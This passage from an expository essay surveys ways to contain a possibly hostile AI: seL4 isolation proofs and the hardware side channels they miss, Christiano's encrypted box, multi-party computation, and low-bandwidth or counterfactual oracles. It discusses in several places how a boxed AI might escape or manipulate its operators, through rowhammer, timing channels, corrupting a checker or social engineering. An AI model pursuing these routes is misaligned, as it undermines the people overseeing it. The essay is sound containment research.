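Murray and colleagues illustrate this with two partitions. Partition 2 can read one page of memory that belongs to partition 1, and partition 1 can send notifications to partition 2. Information may therefore flow from partition 1 to partition 2, but not from partition 2 to partition 1.

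Suppose an operator puts a boxed process in partition 1 and reads its output from partition 2. Take two states that differ only in the contents of partition 2. Since partition 2 is never among the sources for partition 1, the theorem implies that partition 1 will look the same in both after any number of steps. The boxed process cannot find out what the operator's partition contains, or even whether anyone has read the page. But once partition 1 runs, it is among the sources for partition 2. This channel is permitted, so the theorem does not limit what the boxed process writes on the page or what a reader does as a result.

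The same theorem also covers output that must pass through an intermediary, as in Rushby's encryption device. Suppose a checker can read a page in the boxed partition, a network driver can read a page in the checker's partition, and there are no other connections. The boxed process is among the sources for the driver only if the checker runs after it, because until then its new output has not passed through the checker. So the boxed process can influence the network only through the checker.

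This version of noninterference is weaker than Goguen and Meseguer's because it hides what another partition contains but not when that partition ran. Murray and colleagues consider this harmless because partitions take turns on a fixed schedule, which they assume everyone may know. They also assume that every partition can detect the passage of time, at least roughly.

Refinement tends not to preserve security properties. For example, if the specification lets the scheduler pick any ready thread, the code could pick one according to a secret bit, and so reveal the bit, while still refining the specification. Murray and colleagues therefore removed from the specification every choice it left open whose result a user program could see. This took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

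Work on the proof revealed several unintended channels. The kernel deletes an object when its last capability disappears, so a program that deleted its own capability might notice whether another partition still held one to the same object. For each capability that crosses a partition boundary, the proof therefore requires the initial thread to leave a spare copy where no partition can reach it. This closes the channel without rewriting the kernel. The proof for notifications was among the most difficult. When a program sends a notification, the kernel checks whether anybody is waiting for it, and the proof must show that the sender cannot tell.

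### What the theorems assume

Murray and colleagues state their assumptions openly, and seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* keeps a current list. The main ones for the information-flow theorem are:

- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, and the initial thread set the system up correctly.
- The kernel's assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm processors, does what its description says. This includes managing the processor's caches.
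- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- No device writes to memory on its own. Many disk and network devices do this to save time, through *direct memory access* (DMA), and a misbehaving one could overwrite the kernel.
- Only the timer can interrupt the processor. Drivers for other devices have to keep asking whether anything has happened.
- Partitions do not communicate through an outside device.
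- A program gets information only from the processor's registers and from memory that it has permission to read.

The ban on DMA would seriously restrict a large AI model, because the graphics processors that run such models normally read and write main memory directly. The seL4 Foundation allows devices with DMA if someone formally verifies their drivers.

The theorem barely covers timing. Murray and colleagues describe one timing channel they knew the kernel had. A program that makes a system call just before its turn ends can overrun, because the kernel switches partitions only after it finishes the call or reaches a point where the call can safely be paused. The next partition then starts late, and a program in it can detect the delay.

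### How real processors broke the assumptions

A processor keeps copies of recently used data in *caches*, small memories that are much faster than main memory. Caches affect only how long an instruction takes, so programmers' manuals and kernel proofs mostly leave out their contents. But programs can measure time, and *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) describes an attack that uses this, called prime and probe. A spy program fills the cache with its own data, waits while a victim runs, then reads its data again and times each access. A slow access means that the victim used memory that shares that part of the cache. The attack works even though the two programs share no memory and the kernel behaves exactly as its specification requires.

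Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks published in 2018, used such channels to read secrets. Both exploit how fast processors run instructions before determining whether they should, then discard the results if they should not. The discarded work still leaves traces in the cache.

In a Spectre attack, the attacker makes the processor guess wrongly while it runs a victim's code, so that the victim's own instructions briefly handle a secret and leave a trace of it. The confidentiality theorem is still true of the model, but applying it to real hardware assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can flow, and Spectre leaks the secret through one that the model omits.

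Meltdown violated the assumption that a program gets information only from memory it has permission to read. On affected processors, a program could briefly use data from the kernel's memory before the processor blocked the access, and then recover the data from the trace this left in the cache.

Memory disturbance errors such as rowhammer violate a more basic assumption, that memory keeps its contents until something writes to it. A program that can flip a bit in the tables that the memory management unit uses may gain access to memory that the kernel never gave it, which threatens integrity as well as secrecy. The proofs of correctness and integrity assume that such bit flips cannot happen.

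### Time protection

Ge, Yarom and Heiser proposed in 2018 that kernels should isolate programs in time as well as in memory. In 2019, together with Tom Chothia, they described and tested a version for seL4. They require that any hidden processor state that affects speed either belong to one partition alone or be reset to a fixed condition before another partition runs.

The kernel can divide the larger caches by choosing which memory each partition gets. Suppose a cache places data according to the remainder of its memory page's number divided by 16. Pages with different remainders, or *colours*, never compete for the same part of the cache. If one partition gets only pages with colours 0 to 7 and another gets only pages with colours 8 to 15, neither can push the other's data out of the cache.

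This does not work for the small caches and other structures inside each processor core, so the kernel has to *flush* them when it switches partitions. But the flush can also carry a message, because its duration depends on how much data the last program changed. It might take between 20 and 50 microseconds, for example, and the next program could measure that delay. The kernel therefore always waits until the longest possible switching time has passed.

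Liang reports that the measured slowdown was minimal. But in the example, a partition with half the colours can use only half the machine's memory, even if its neighbour leaves the other half idle. Sison attributes this poor use of memory to the colours' fixed, equal size. Intel processors also had no instruction to flush only the innermost cache, and flushing all the larger ones with it is slow.

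Time protection also needs help from the hardware. Ge found that all the Intel-type and Arm processors in the study lacked a way to flush some of their internal state, and that on some of them certain channels were impossible to close. Sison lists what a processor should provide:

- an instruction that resets all the state inside a core;
- a reliable way to wait until a set time;
- a large cache that the kernel can divide flexibly and flush one part at a time.

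An experimental processor platform from ETH Zürich called Cheshire now has all of these. It uses RISC-V, an openly published instruction set.

The kernel also needs a known limit on how long a switch can take. Trustworthy Systems once calculated such limits for seL4, but had to stop for recent Arm processors because Arm no longer published worst-case instruction times (*WCET*). Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues have revived the work (*Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, 2026), but in July 2026 they were still establishing reliable instruction times.

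### The unfinished proof of time protection

Measurements can show that time protection closes the channels tested. The Sydney group is extending the 2013 theorem to show that time protection closes every channel in a model of the caches. The extended state includes the exact time, the state the kernel flushes, and the current partition's share of the larger caches. Noninterference for this extended state would rule out timing channels through it.

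The main obstacle is the kernel. Colouring restricts ordinary programs, but the kernel can access any address, and each access may leave a trace in another partition's share of the cache. The group therefore has to prove that while the kernel works for one partition, it accesses only addresses that belong to that partition. Nobody had yet proved this in November 2025, when Liang developed a method for carrying such a result from a higher-level version of the kernel down to the C code. He tried it on a few simple functions and had to assume the result for a complicated one.

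An earlier approach recorded every address the kernel touched as part of the specification's state. Many existing proofs then failed because they relied on certain operations leaving the state unchanged, and those operations now updated the record. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, counts more than 685 places where the old proofs still failed after the first repairs. According to the talk's abstract in the seL4 Summit programme (2026), a new approach has removed the main cause of these failures. The proof was still in progress in September 2026.

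The group is first working on a theorem that covers only total isolation, in which partitions exchange no information. This suits a cloud company whose customers share a computer but don't interact. A useful sandbox needs at least a one-way flow, and Sison's plan leaves the proof for one-way flows until later. The 2013 theorem already covers them but doesn't cover timing, so no theorem about seL4 currently covers both an output channel and the caches.

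### The gap between model and machine

Even a finished proof would be about a model. The argument that a real machine contains a program has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Effects}_{\text{model}}(S, P) \subseteq E}_{\text{proved}} \qquad \underbrace{\mathrm{Effects}_{\text{machine}}(S, P) \subseteq \mathrm{Effects}_{\text{model}}(S, P)}_{\text{assumed}}$$

The assumed part is another form of effect exclusivity. Mathematics alone cannot establish it, because it is partly a claim about a physical object. The seL4 Foundation gives the example of a cosmic ray that changes a bit in memory, after which the proof no longer covers the kernel's behavior.

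Murray and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, in which engineers move seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads, and forget to make the kernel clear them when it switches partitions. One partition could then leave a message there for the next. The old proof might still pass, because its model does not include the registers.

Engineers can add a missing effect to the model, as the Sydney group is doing with caches and time. Heat is another such effect. A program can warm a chip by working it hard, and another program might detect this through a temperature sensor or because the processor slows down to cool. Engineers could add temperature to the model, with rules for how it rises and falls. The proof would then cover heat, but it would also assume that those rules are right. Each addition replaces one assumption about the hardware with a more detailed one,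 which somebody still has to check against the real chip.

One reply is that engineers can make the gap small without proving anything about it. They can measure known channels, as Ge and colleagues did. They can shield the machine, keep it in a locked room and use memory that corrects flipped bits. They can also choose simpler hardware, since Spectre doesn't work on a processor that never runs instructions ahead of time. Murray and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove every timing channel from ordinary modern hardware, and likewise recommend reducing the rate of leakage to suit the risk.

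This is a good reply for random faults, because engineers can measure how often they occur and their effects do not depend on the program's purpose. It is weaker for channels that a capable program might look for, because a test shows only how much leaked in the experiments that someone thought to run, whereas the theorem covers every program. Engineers had tested processors for decades before 2018 without noticing the flaws that Spectre and Meltdown exploit.

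How much a timing leak matters depends on which way the information flows. To send a message out through timing, a boxed process needs a receiver that measures the delays and can decode them. If the operators control all the other software on the machine, there may be no such receiver. A process can use a Spectre attack to read secrets without a receiver, because it measures the delays itself, but the operators can keep valuable secrets off the machine. Rowhammer needs neither a receiver nor a secret, and it can change the data that enforces the isolation. For a machine that runs a single hostile program, evidence that its memory resists Rowhammer is therefore more useful than slowing its timing channels further.

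## A program run under encryption

The seL4 theorems cover only the hardware effects in their model, and real chips have others. If nothing the hardware did depended on the boxed process, nobody would need a complete list of those effects. In 2010 Paul Christiano, later a well-known AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to achieve this in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The operators encrypt the AI system, and a computer runs it without decrypting it.

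### Computing on encrypted values

*Fully homomorphic encryption* (FHE) lets a computer compute with encrypted data without the key, and the result is encrypted too. Craig Gentry found the first such scheme shortly before Christiano's post. As Kun explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about FHE*, adding or multiplying two encrypted values gives an encryption of the sum or product of the values inside.

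A toy scheme for single bits shows how this can work. The secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, add to it a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. To decrypt, divide by 101 and look at the remainder, which is odd if the bit was 1 and even if it was 0. Two encryptions of the bit 1 might be

$$1 + 6 + 7 \times 101 = 714 \qquad\qquad 1 + 4 + 12 \times 101 = 1217$$

A computer that has never seen the number 101 can still calculate

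$$714 + 1217 = 1931 \qquad\qquad 714 \times 1217 = 868{,}938$$

The key holder divides these by 101 and gets remainders of 12 and 35. Since 12 is even, the sum encrypts 0, which is the exclusive or (XOR) of 1 and 1. Since 35 is odd, the product encrypts 1, which is 1 AND 1. XOR, AND and the constant 1 are enough to build any logic circuit, so the computer can run any calculation of a fixed length this way. To let other people encrypt, the key holder publishes many encryptions of 0, and each person adds a random selection of these to their bit.

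The remainders grow with each step and eventually cause errors. If the computer multiplies 868,938 by 1217 again, the remainder should be 35 × 5 = 175. This is more than 101, so the key holder gets 74 and reads a 0 instead of the correct 1. Gentry's remedy is *bootstrapping*. The computer runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key, and gets a fresh encryption of the same bit with a small remainder. Real schemes use far larger numbers than this one, and bootstrapping takes up much of their running time.

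Several of Christiano's readers objected that FHE hides only a program's data, and that the computer must still know which program it is running. He answered that a program is also data, for the interpreter that runs it. The host computer runs a public interpreter, and the encrypted AI system is the interpreter's input. The host can't see which way an "if" goes, so it calculates both branches and combines them. If $c$ is the encrypted condition and $a$ and $b$ are the results of the branches, the combined result is

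$$(c \text{ AND } a) \text{ XOR } ((1 \text{ XOR } c) \text{ AND } b)$$

The host also can't see whether the program has finished, so it runs for a number of steps that the operators chose in advance.

### Christiano's box

Christiano imagines an AI system called Hal that is clever enough to design a "friendly" AI, meaning one that reliably acts in humanity's interest, but that may itself be hostile. The operators proceed as follows:

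1. They create a public and a secret key, encrypt Hal and all the data it needs with the public key, and keep the secret key well away from the host.
2. The host runs Hal under encryption. Hal's output is an encrypted string of a fixed length.
3. The operators destroy Hal.
4. The host runs a fixed checker on the string, still under encryption. The checker's verdict is a single encrypted bit, which is 1 if the string is the code of an AI that the checker can certify as friendly.
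5. The key holder decrypts that one bit.
6. If it is 0, the operators do nothing more. If it is 1, the host runs the certified AI under encryption, and the key holder decrypts only that AI's output.

The same procedure works with more modest checkers. Suppose the operators want the prime factors of a large number, in ascending order. The checker tests that each factor is prime and that their product is the original number. There is only one right answer, so Hal can supply or withhold it but cannot choose what it contains. Where several answers would pass, Hal's choice among them is another permitted channel. Christiano also suggests having Hal look for a short program that predicts some physical data, with a checker that reports only whether Hal found one.

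Nothing that depends on Hal reaches the outside in readable form until step 5. If the verdict is 0, Hal has sent one bit in total.

### The security argument

An encryption scheme of this kind is secure if no efficient test can tell encryptions of two different messages apart. Let $P$ be the boxed program, and let $B$ be a harmless program of the same length, such as one that does nothing. For every efficient test $D$ that lacks the secret key,

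$$\big|\Pr[D(\mathrm{Enc}(P)) = 1] - \Pr[D(\mathrm{Enc}(B)) = 1]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a number far too small to matter in practice.

Suppose Hal could make the laboratory lights flicker in one run out of ten, and the lights never flicker when the host runs $B$. We could then use the laboratory as a test $D$ that runs an encrypted program on the host and returns 1 if the lights flicker. For this test, the difference in the formula is 0.1. The test uses only the public key and takes no longer than the run, so it would break the encryption scheme. If the scheme is secure, Hal cannot make the lights flicker, and the same reasoning applies to any other detectable effect.

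This is Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference, except that it compares the boxed process with a harmless substitute $B$ instead of with no process, and it allows a negligible difference. The host still draws power and gives off heat, but in the same amounts as if it were running $B$.

Earlier designs had to assume effect exclusivity, but here most of it follows from the argument. One reader suggested that the AI could send Morse code by alternating long and short pauses. Christiano replied that a program under encryption cannot pause, because the host performs the same operations whatever the hidden values are. This closes the timing channel that the Sydney group is still working on for seL4. The boxed process also cannot use Rowhammer, because it does not control the pattern of memory accesses. Christiano treats the host as an adversary, so the argument holds however many flaws the host's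 operating system and processor have.

But the host's flaws matter in step 4, because a host that runs the checker incorrectly could report a 1 for a string that should have failed. Hal cannot cause such an error but could benefit from one, so the machine that runs the checker belongs in the trusted computing base, even though the machine that runs Hal does not.

Another reader proposed that Hal could use the public key to encrypt messages until it found one whose encrypted form was a message the operators could read. This fails because encryption is randomised. Hal doesn't know which random numbers the operators used, so it can't predict what its own encrypted state looks like from outside.

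### Hard problems, keys and leaks

The security of FHE depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions or more. Many current schemes use a problem called *learning with errors*. An attacker sees many sums of multiples of some secret numbers, each with a small random error added, and has to find the secret numbers. Without the errors, this would be school algebra. With them, nobody has found an efficient method or proved that none exists. Such a proof would also settle the P versus NP question. The theorem about the box therefore shows only that if Hal can affect the host detectably, then somebody can solve a problem that cryptographers have failed to solve. Bootstrapping usually adds the assumption that an encrypted copy of the secret key reveals nothing.

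In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems. Aaronson explained in *That IACR preprint* that it did not quite break the main lattice systems, but that a full quantum break of learning with errors would destroy FHE and much else. Within days other researchers found an error in the algorithm that Chen could not repair. AI systems are now getting better at cryptanalysis. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), welcomes the timing because the world is just moving to encryption standards based on newer problems, and attacks by AI will either show that those problems are weak or give people real confidence in them.

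If the assumption turned out to be false, the operators would lose the proof, but Hal would not automatically get out. It would still not know its own encrypted state, and something outside would probably have to do the decoding.

The argument also assumes that the whole laboratory counts as an efficient test. Christiano accepts that he could be wrong about this if physics allows a kind of computation that physicists don't expect. The argument further assumes that neither the host nor Hal's input contains the secret key.

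Whoever holds the key can defeat the protection. One reader pointed out that a key holder might decrypt a rejected answer out of curiosity. Christiano hoped to destroy the original key and keep a restricted one that decrypts only approved outputs, though he admitted that no existing encryption scheme included this. One way to make such a key would be program obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that people can run it but learn nothing else from it. The scrambled program would contain the key and run the checker before decrypting anything. Cryptographers had already shown that perfect obfuscation is impossible for programs in general, but Christiano later noted credible proposals for a weaker form, which he expected to be even slower than FHE.

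*Quantum Key Leasing for PKE and FHE with a Classical Lessor* (2023) describes a homomorphic encryption scheme whose decryption key is a quantum state. Whoever issued the key can later demand proof that the recipient has deleted it.

Physical leakage remains a danger wherever the key or the unencrypted program is present. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023) gives the example of the 131-B2, an encryption machine that the US Army and Navy used in the Second World War. The machine used the one-time pad, which is provably perfectly secret, but a researcher at Bell Labs noticed by chance that an oscilloscope elsewhere in the laboratory spiked whenever the machine combined the message with the key, and the spikes revealed the message. According to the post, such a leak occurs during encryption, not while the host runs the encrypted program. In Christiano's box, the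 machines that need shielding are therefore those that encrypt Hal and decrypt the verdict.

Hal also has to exist before anyone can encrypt it, and training an AI system means running it many times. If the operators train Hal without encryption, the box protects them only from what Hal does afterwards.

### Disputes about the checker and about people

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the checker. He gave a "very low" probability that people could build a hostile superintelligence and prove that a mind it built was friendly, yet could not build a friendly mind themselves. The proof techniques he had in mind would preserve the programmers' good intentions while an AI modified itself, but would not work on a finished AI from a hostile source. Another reader compared Christiano's checker to a space suit for horses, which nobody needed because people who could reach the moon could also build electric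 rovers.

Christiano answered that the chance of building a friendly AI before a hostile one also seemed very low to him, and that if he and Yudkowsky were both right, "then we are in trouble". But he thought Yudkowsky underrated how much a superintelligence could help. Hal would have to supply a proof along with its design, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. People would need only a formal language for stating what friendliness is, though he conceded that this might be as hard as the original problem. He saw the quarantine and the checker as separate problems and thought the checker was the weak point.

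That division seems right. Nobody has written a formal definition of friendliness, so step 4 cannot work as Christiano first described it. The security argument for steps 1 to 3 doesn't involve friendliness and applies equally to the checker for prime factors.

A different worry was that Hal might corrupt the checker. Hal can send the checker millions of bits, even though the operators see only one. Christiano's defence is to use a checker simple enough for people to prove that no string of the agreed length makes it misbehave. One reader suggested using several checkers, reasoning that if each of two has an exploitable flaw with probability one half, both do with probability one quarter. A second reader replied that he couldn't see how anyone would know the flaws were independent.

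Some readers argued that the boxed system could sway people without sending anything, because people may care morally about what happens inside the box. Suppose the operators believe that Hal can create humanlike minds in the box, and that these minds will die when the operators switch it off. Hal can predict that the operators would not want to kill them, and may count on that. Christiano replied that this danger exists before anyone puts an AI in a box, and that running an AI under encryption is no worse than leaving its code lying around. A reader answered that a running system feels more real to people than a file does.

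The security argument supports Christiano on one point, because the operators see exactly what they would see if the host were running a program that does nothing. Any reason they have to open the box must therefore come from what they knew or believed before they started the program. They may still open it. Christiano expected that a boxed AI that did productive work for society would almost certainly be let out "without ever saying anything at all".

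### What encryption costs

Christiano guessed in 2010 that one step of a modern processor would take about 300 homomorphic operations, and that with dedicated hardware a program would run "only a couple billion times slower". He thought research could reduce this to a factor of about 100, and that programs in a suitable language might even run only ten times slower on twenty times as many processors. A reader pointed out that a simple design has to touch every memory address at every step to keep the host from learning which one the program uses. With 500 megabytes of memory, this alone slows the program by a factor of 500 million.

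Neural networks are better suited than most programs to running under encryption because they multiply and add in a fixed pattern, with few hidden branches. But AI computation also includes non-linear steps such as sorting, and Xue, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found it unclear whether existing methods could support the full range. Several groups have since published measurements.

- *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes to generate one token, a word or part of a word, with Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. An earlier system, THOR, had needed 10.43 minutes for BERT-base, a model with roughly a hundred million.
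- *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) reports running an input of 128 tokens through the same model 4.51 times as fast as THOR's method, which took 1,651.9 seconds. That works out at about six minutes on a single H100, a high-end graphics processor.
- Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, need 544 seconds per token for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, after a first step of 4,630 seconds that processes the prompt. They also used one H100. Without their optimisations, each token took 4,715 seconds.

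Without encryption, an H100 generates a token in about a hundredth of a second or less with either Llama-3-8B or GPT-2 small. Encryption therefore slows generation by a factor of roughly 10,000 for *Cachemir* and at least 50,000 for Kanpak and Unat.

The slower figure is more relevant to a sandbox. Kanpak and Unat explain that earlier systems must send each new token back to the client, who has the key, before generating the next. In a sandbox, this would mean decrypting everything the AI writes, one token at a time, before any checker had seen it. Kanpak and Unat's system chooses each token under encryption and feeds it back into the model, so the client can stay offline until the end. At that system's speed, a thousand-token answer would take more than six days.

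Christiano's box would be even slower than this. These systems are built to protect a customer's prompt, so designs such as *Cachemir* leave the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unencrypted. The host's behaviour may then depend on the weights, and the security argument covers only what the model computes from the hidden prompt. To hide the weights as well, the host would have to multiply encrypted numbers by other encrypted numbers throughout, which takes longer than multiplying them by unencrypted ones.

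More hardware does not always help. *TurboFHE* (2026) found that an earlier system ran more slowly on eight graphics processors than on four because the links between them could not carry the data fast enough. *TurboFHE* divides the work based on predictions of such delays.

*FHE Can't Save Us* (2024), a LessWrong post since revised, concludes that encrypted boxes are infeasible. It estimates that encryption slows a program by a factor of a thousand to a million, and that several breakthroughs in algorithms and manufacturing might reduce this to between ten and a hundred. Even a factor of ten would be too much for a company that already spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, and companies have little reason to restrict a product they want to sell.

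The measurements support the post's overall range, but not its formula, in which the overhead doubles with each further operation in a sequence. Bootstrapping keeps the overhead per operation bounded; otherwise the runs with GPT-2 and Llama could not have finished. The argument is strongest against encrypting a whole training run. Operators who want one very valuable answer from an existing model might be willing to wait weeks for it if they trusted the checker.

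The post's other objection is that a working box would concentrate power in whoever holds the key. It suggests splitting the key among representatives of several countries or institutions, so that a minimum number of them must agree before anyone can decrypt. This would also help guard against the curious key holder. Christiano later wrote that the cryptography in his proposal was fine, but that he no longer endorsed the idea or found it interesting.

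### Boxes without a hardness assumption

The 2023 post on perfect secrecy proposed a box meant to hold even if every lattice problem turned out to be easy. It relied on Min Liang's encryption scheme for quantum computers, which was supposed to hide the program completely and make it at most three times slower. The author did not plan to decrypt anything. He hoped only that if somebody ran a superintelligence anyway, it would do less damage in the box. Even with a proof that thousands of cryptographers had accepted, he gave such a box only a 5 per cent chance of holding.

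Four months later, in *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* (2024), he reported that the scheme leaks. One basic quantum operation flips a second bit if a first bit is 1. When the host applied it to encrypted bits, the encrypted state changed if the first bit was 1 and stayed the same if it was 0, so the host could read the bit by comparing the state before and after. His repair works for some quantum operations, but not enough of them to run every program.

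In July 2026 he proposed a different method in *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. *Secure multi-party computation*, which two groups of cryptographers developed in the 1980s, splits a program among several computers so that the data on any one computer reveals nothing about it. To share the number 4, the operator picks a random straight line that has the value 4 at zero, such as $4 + 3x$, and gives each of three computers one of its values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 10 and 13. Any two of these values determine the line and therefore the secret. A single value reveals nothing about the secret, provided the arithmetic wraps round at some fixed number, as on a clock.

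If the operator also shares the number 5, using the line $5 + x$, the computers receive 6, 7 and 8. Each adds its two values, and the results 13, 17 and 21 lie on the line $9 + 4x$. The computers now share the number 9 without any of them having seen 4, 5 or 9. Multiplying works in a similar way but produces a curve instead of a line, and the computers have to exchange messages to turn it back into a line. The method can't compute AND with only two computers, so it needs at least three.

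The security argument is the same as Christiano's, except that it doesn't rely on a problem being hard to solve. Each computer handles numbers that look random whatever the program is. If Hal could make one of the computers do something noticeable, that computer's owner would learn something about Hal, which is provably impossible even with unlimited computing power.

The method replaces the hard problem with the assumption that no two of the three computers ever combine what they hold. Any two together hold the complete program, so a radio signal that carried one computer's values to another would defeat the scheme. The post recommends placing the computers at least a kilometre apart, underground and in metal cages that block radio waves, but says that even this may not be enough. With more computers, the scheme can tolerate leaks among a few of them. The basic version also assumes that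 every computer follows the protocol and that the messages between them stay private.

The author tested the method on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule and in which one can build a working computer. It ran about three times slower than the same grid without protection. A real box would be slower still, because all three "computers" in the test were parts of one program on one machine. Separate computers have to exchange messages for each layer of AND operations, although they can prepare some of these messages in advance. A signal takes 3.3 microseconds to cross a kilometre, during which an ordinary processor goes through some ten thousand cycles. Neural networks also need far more complicated arithmetic than the Game of Life. *FESC* (2026) cites a paper on a multi-party system called PUMA, which, according to the paper's title, runs secure inference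 with LLaMA-7B, a language model of similar size to Llama-3-8B, "in five minutes".

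## An oracle that may give only a few possible answers

Even the operators of an encrypted box eventually decrypt some of its output. If the sandbox is perfect, the program inside affects the outside only through the answers people read, so its influence depends on which answers it may give and what people do with them.

### The leakproof singularity

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses "singularity" for a rapid rise to superintelligence, in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. He considers a *leakproof* singularity, in which people build AI systems inside a simulated world whose laws let nothing out, and study them there before deciding whether to give them access to our world. He calls this impossible, or at least pointless, because a system that people cannot observe is of no use to them, and once they observe it, information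 has leaked out and affected them.

Chalmers thought that a superintelligent system that could talk with people would get out if it wanted to. It could tell them which diseases it would cure once free, or work out from human psychology which messages would lead to its release. Even without conversation, a system that had read human writing could behave in a way that led people watching it to let it out. Chalmers therefore wanted to keep information about people from reaching the system, much as Dalrymple does, but he noted that a simulated world always carries some traces of its designers. He expected this method to allow a period of fairly safe observation while AI systems were still weak, but to fail against a superintelligence.

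Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, replied with a confinement protocol. Open-ended questions let a system try *social engineering*, manipulating people into granting it access. Yampolskiy would ask only "safe questions" with restricted answers. A question is safe if a human could have answered it without the system's help. For example, a chemist who plans to test three catalysts anyway might ask which to test first, and the answer could shorten or lengthen her search. The protocol rules out answers that people could never have found themselves, which may be the most valuable ones. Yampolskiy claims only that it might delay the harm. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he considers long-term secure confinement unlikely.

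*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses the general case of an *oracle*, an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* lists the remaining risks: people may fall into traps, give in to social engineering, or come to depend on the oracle. It still calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs, which is plausible because an unrestricted system could give the same answers and do other things too.

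### Counting the answers

The operators can restrict an oracle further by fixing the list of possible answers in advance. A choice among $k$ answers carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information, so "yes" or "no" carries at most one bit and a choice among 32 answers at most five. Twenty yes/no answers allow

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

different sequences. This is true even if the operators choose each question after seeing the previous answer, because each answer at most doubles the number of possible sequences. The count has to include everything the operators can observe. If the oracle may also stay silent, each question has three possible results, and twenty questions allow $3^{20}$ sequences, or about 3.5 billion.

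If the answers are the process's only effect, it can choose between at most $k$ outcomes, but its surroundings determine what those outcomes are. Suppose a chemical plant is shut down after a fault, and its managers will restart it if the oracle answers "yes". A cooling valve is stuck, and the reactor will explode if anyone restarts it. The answer "yes" carries one bit and destroys the plant, perhaps along with the town around it. It carries one bit whether the plant makes soap or nerve gas, so the managers can't judge how bad the worst outcome is from the number of bits.

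Counting does give a useful limit if the operators know how dangerous *random* answers would be. Let $p$ be the probability of disaster if they ignored the oracle and drew one of the $k$ possible sequences by lot. Then

$$\text{for every program } P:\quad \Pr[\text{disaster with } P \text{ in the box}] \le k\,p$$

To prove this, fix the state of the world, including any facts available only to the process, and let $d_s$ be the probability of disaster if the sequence of answers is $s$. If the sequence is drawn by lot, the probability of disaster is the average of the $d_s$. At worst, the process picks the sequence with the largest $d_s$. This largest value is no greater than the sum of the $d_s$, which is $k$ times their average. Averaging over the possible states of the world then gives the result.

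Suppose one restart in fifty would cause an explosion. If managers tossed a coin to decide whether to restart the plant, the probability of an explosion would be 1/100, so with a yes/no oracle it is at most twice that, or 2/100. Always restarting without asking would carry the same 2/100 risk. If a hospital asks which of two well-tested drugs to use, and each kills one patient in 100,000, even a hostile oracle can't raise the death rate above two in 100,000.

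The limit soon becomes useless as the oracle answers more questions. With twenty yes/no answers, the operators can pick one compound from a list of 1,048,576 by repeatedly asking which half of the remaining list contains it. If exactly one compound on the list is a deadly poison that nobody would recognise, the oracle could lead them to it every time, whereas a random choice would select it about once in a million tries.

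### Oracles with nothing to gain

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and chooses outputs to maximise a numerical *reward*. It gets the highest possible reward if people release it, and at least one output would eventually lead them to do so. (Such a release is not an escape, because the output goes through the interface.) An oracle that can say anything will then choose that output. The paper proposes two designs that prevent this.

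Their *low-bandwidth oracle* must choose from a list that contains no such output. The shortest list is "yes" and "no", and both are very unlikely to get the oracle released. For longer answers, the operators might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. The estimate is a judgement about how people respond to messages, which a proof about the sandbox does not cover.

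The design also limits what the oracle can gain. Suppose the question is which of five companies' shares will do best over the coming week. At the end of the week, the operators give a reward of 1 if the oracle named the best performer, 0.75 if it named the second best, and so on down to 0. The reward must be *episodic*, meaning the oracle acts only to increase the reward for its current answer. Otherwise it might give a series of individually harmless answers that together lead to its release.

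The same danger arises if the operators split a question between oracles. Suppose they trust messages of up to five bits but need to choose among 1,024 possibilities, so they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle has only 32 possible answers, all harmless alone, but some of the $32 \times 32$ combinations may be harmful. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the split safe only if the operators can judge and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

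A low-bandwidth oracle can also make its own predictions come true. If it names a company, investors may buy the shares and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against questions where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

Their *counterfactual oracle* avoids this problem, and its answers can be of any length. With a small probability, say one in a hundred, an *erasure* occurs, which means that nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system then waits for the event in question, compares it with the prediction, and gives the oracle its reward. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer. Let $o$ be the prediction, let $F$ be the true value, and let $I$ be 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. One suitable reward is

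$$R = -I \times (F - o)^2$$

Given an erasure, the expected reward is

$$-\mathrm{Var}(F \mid \text{erasure}) - \big(\mathbb{E}[F \mid \text{erasure}] - o\big)^2$$

The oracle therefore does best by predicting the average value of $F$ in cases where nobody reads the answer. In those cases the answer cannot influence $F$, and in all other cases the oracle gets no reward, so it has no reason to manipulate its readers.

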